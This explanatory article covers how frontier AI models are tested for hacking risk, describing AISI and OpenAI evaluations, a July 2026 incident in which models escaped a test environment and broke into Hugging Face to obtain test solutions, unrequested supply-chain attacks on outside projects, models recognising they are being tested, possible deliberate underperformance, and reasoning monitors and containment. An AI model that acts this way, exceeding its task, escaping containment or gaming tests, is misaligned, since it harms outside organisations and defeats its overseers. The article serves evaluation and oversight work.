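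OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Those safeguards would hinder a persistent user of the public service, but not someone who stole the weights.

### Attacks that nobody requested

In September AISI published a test of what Astra does when a legitimate task goes badly. The model worked on difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of every action, and OpenAI's cyber filters were off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on outside software projects in 29.2% of runs.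 The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

This doesn't mean that the released product attacks outsiders in 29.2% of tasks, or even in 29.2% of hacking tasks. A rough estimate of the rate in real use is

r = s × a × m

where s is the share of tasks that resemble the test, a is the attack rate in those tasks and m is the share of attacks that the safeguards miss. AISI's figure is an estimate of a. If one task in 10,000 resembled the test and the safeguards missed 5% of attacks (both invented figures), r would be 0.0001 × 0.292 × 0.05, or about 1.5 attacks per million tasks.

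It is uncertain whether the results would hold outside the simulation. Astra often reasoned that its surroundings might be simulated, and it may attack less readily when it believes the targets are real. But it could also mistake a real system for a simulated one. AISI points to earlier incidents in which other companies' models made this mistake before taking real actions outside their task.

The wording of the instructions also matters a great deal. OpenAI's system card gives a lower AISI figure for pre-release Astra, 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. A customer who states clearly what an agent may access can apparently prevent most of these attacks.

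The two models ranked the other way round in another test. OpenAI put a forbidden but tempting target beside some of its hardest hacking problems, again without production safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not train Astra specifically for this test, though it penalised cheating in other tasks. Whichever test is more realistic, neither rate measures a model's general tendency to exceed its instructions. A worst-case estimate for Astra would use AISI's result, because Astra behaved worse in that test.

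The results show how much depends on the safeguards around the model. For Astra, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The monitor runs alongside the model and doesn't approve each step in advance, so OpenAI accepts that some harm could occur before the monitor intervenes.

### Tests that harmed outsiders

The Hugging Face incident showed that worst-case testing can cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. OpenAI (2026) explains that both models had reduced cyber refusals for the evaluation, and that it ran them without the usual filters to estimate their maximum ability. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the solutions to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

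OpenAI's chief scientist said in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had not been monitoring the prototype because it had underestimated what the model could do. Testers have to choose the containment before they see the test results, and a model that exceeds expectations is the most likely to break out of it. They should therefore design containment for the most capable model they could plausibly be testing, instead of relying on the previous model's score.

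OpenAI has since changed how it tests:

- It monitors all tool use by Astra models, including in evaluations and training.
- It isolates higher-risk work more strictly and encrypts Astra's saved weights.
- A new model has to pass alignment tests before staff can use it internally.
- It uses a version of the hacking test from the incident that stays offline throughout each run.
- It gives outside testers recommended security controls for risky evaluations.

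In July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in its own hacking evaluations. Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems after a misconfiguration left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet.

AISI deliberately gave models internet access in one hacking exercise. In 122 runs, it found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, spread over ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to OpenAI, AISI allowed the access so that the models could download tools and work more like a human attacker, and it turned off Sol's filters to measure the model's underlying ability. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that models in these conditions attacked real targets. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI is now restricting internet access and adding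 live monitoring, and is reviewing its tests so that containment doesn't depend on the model's restraint.

These precautions may lower the scores, because a model in a sealed environment has only what the testers provide, while an attacker can look things up and download tools. Testers can partly make up for this by supplying more tools and documents in advance, but they have to guess what the attacker would have looked for. A report should therefore state what the model could access and allow for the missing tools in its safety margin.

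### What thorough testing costs

The tokens for a capability test can be cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 in total at the median price. The five months AISI spent building the network must have cost far more. Both Astra models solved it at the first opportunity, and a test that every new model passes can't measure further progress, so AISI already has to build a harder version.

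Testing safeguards takes much more computing, because testers have to search for rare failures. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, an older data-centre chip, or about 23 years on a single chip. The estimate leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, 200,000 hours would cost $300,000. OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks, which it then tried to fix. Four outside red-teaming companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

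Testers can reduce this cost by spending more selectively. AISI has published optstop, a tool that continues a test where the result is uncertain and stops it where the estimate is already precise. This helps measure a rate under fixed conditions, but a precise estimate can still be too low if the scaffold is poor.

Evaluators had limited time to test Astra before release. Apollo had three days, and the model showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way. AISI also had limited time to test whether monitors could follow Astra's reasoning, and it did not complete the part of that work that involved agents.

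### What a report should disclose

Critics of published results have questioned both how hard testers tried and which findings companies emphasise. Greenblatt and colleagues questioned Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 because the training examples came from a weaker model. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Socket complains that OpenAI's launch announcement presented Astra as much better behaved than Sol and left out the independent findings that pointed the other way. OpenAI published those findings in the system card the same day, but anyone who read only the announcement would have got the wrong impression.

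OpenAI addresses the question of effort partly by saying that its results are only a lower bound. It also says it keeps some details of its safeguards in an internal report because they could help attackers. That is a sound reason to withhold jailbreaks and unpatched flaws, but not the number of attempts or tokens. Irregular's article on Astra, for example, explains its three sets of challenges but omits how many attempts or tokens the model had and which safeguards were on.

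A reader needs at least the following to judge a low score:

| Information | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| Version of the model, and which safeguards were on | Whether the score measures ability, safeguards or both |
| Tools, internet access and any fine-tuning | Whether the attacker could have had a better set-up |
| Tokens, hours and cost per attempt | Whether the model ran out of budget |
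| Number of attempts and the scoring rule | Whether the score is an average or the best of several |
| Treatment of refusals | How much the score would change under another rule |
| Analysis of failures | Whether the model lacked the ability or the test was faulty |
| Outsiders' access and time | How much weight their failure to find a problem can bear |

The scoring rule alone can change how capable a model appears. Astra solved nine of Irregular's ten long hacking scenarios at least once, but succeeded in only 59% of attempts on average. The nine-in-ten figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 59% average to one who has a single chance.

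Failure analysis is the hardest item for readers to supply themselves. On a protein test that OpenAI has since retired, the ordinary and helpful-only versions of Astra both scored 0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. A drop to zero in a generally stronger model could mean that it lacked the skill, misunderstood the task or underperformed deliberately. OpenAI read transcripts from this test and found that some earlier versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test software that each question had only one right answer. That is a good reason to retire the test, but knowing this would tend to raise a model's score, so it doesn't explain the zero.
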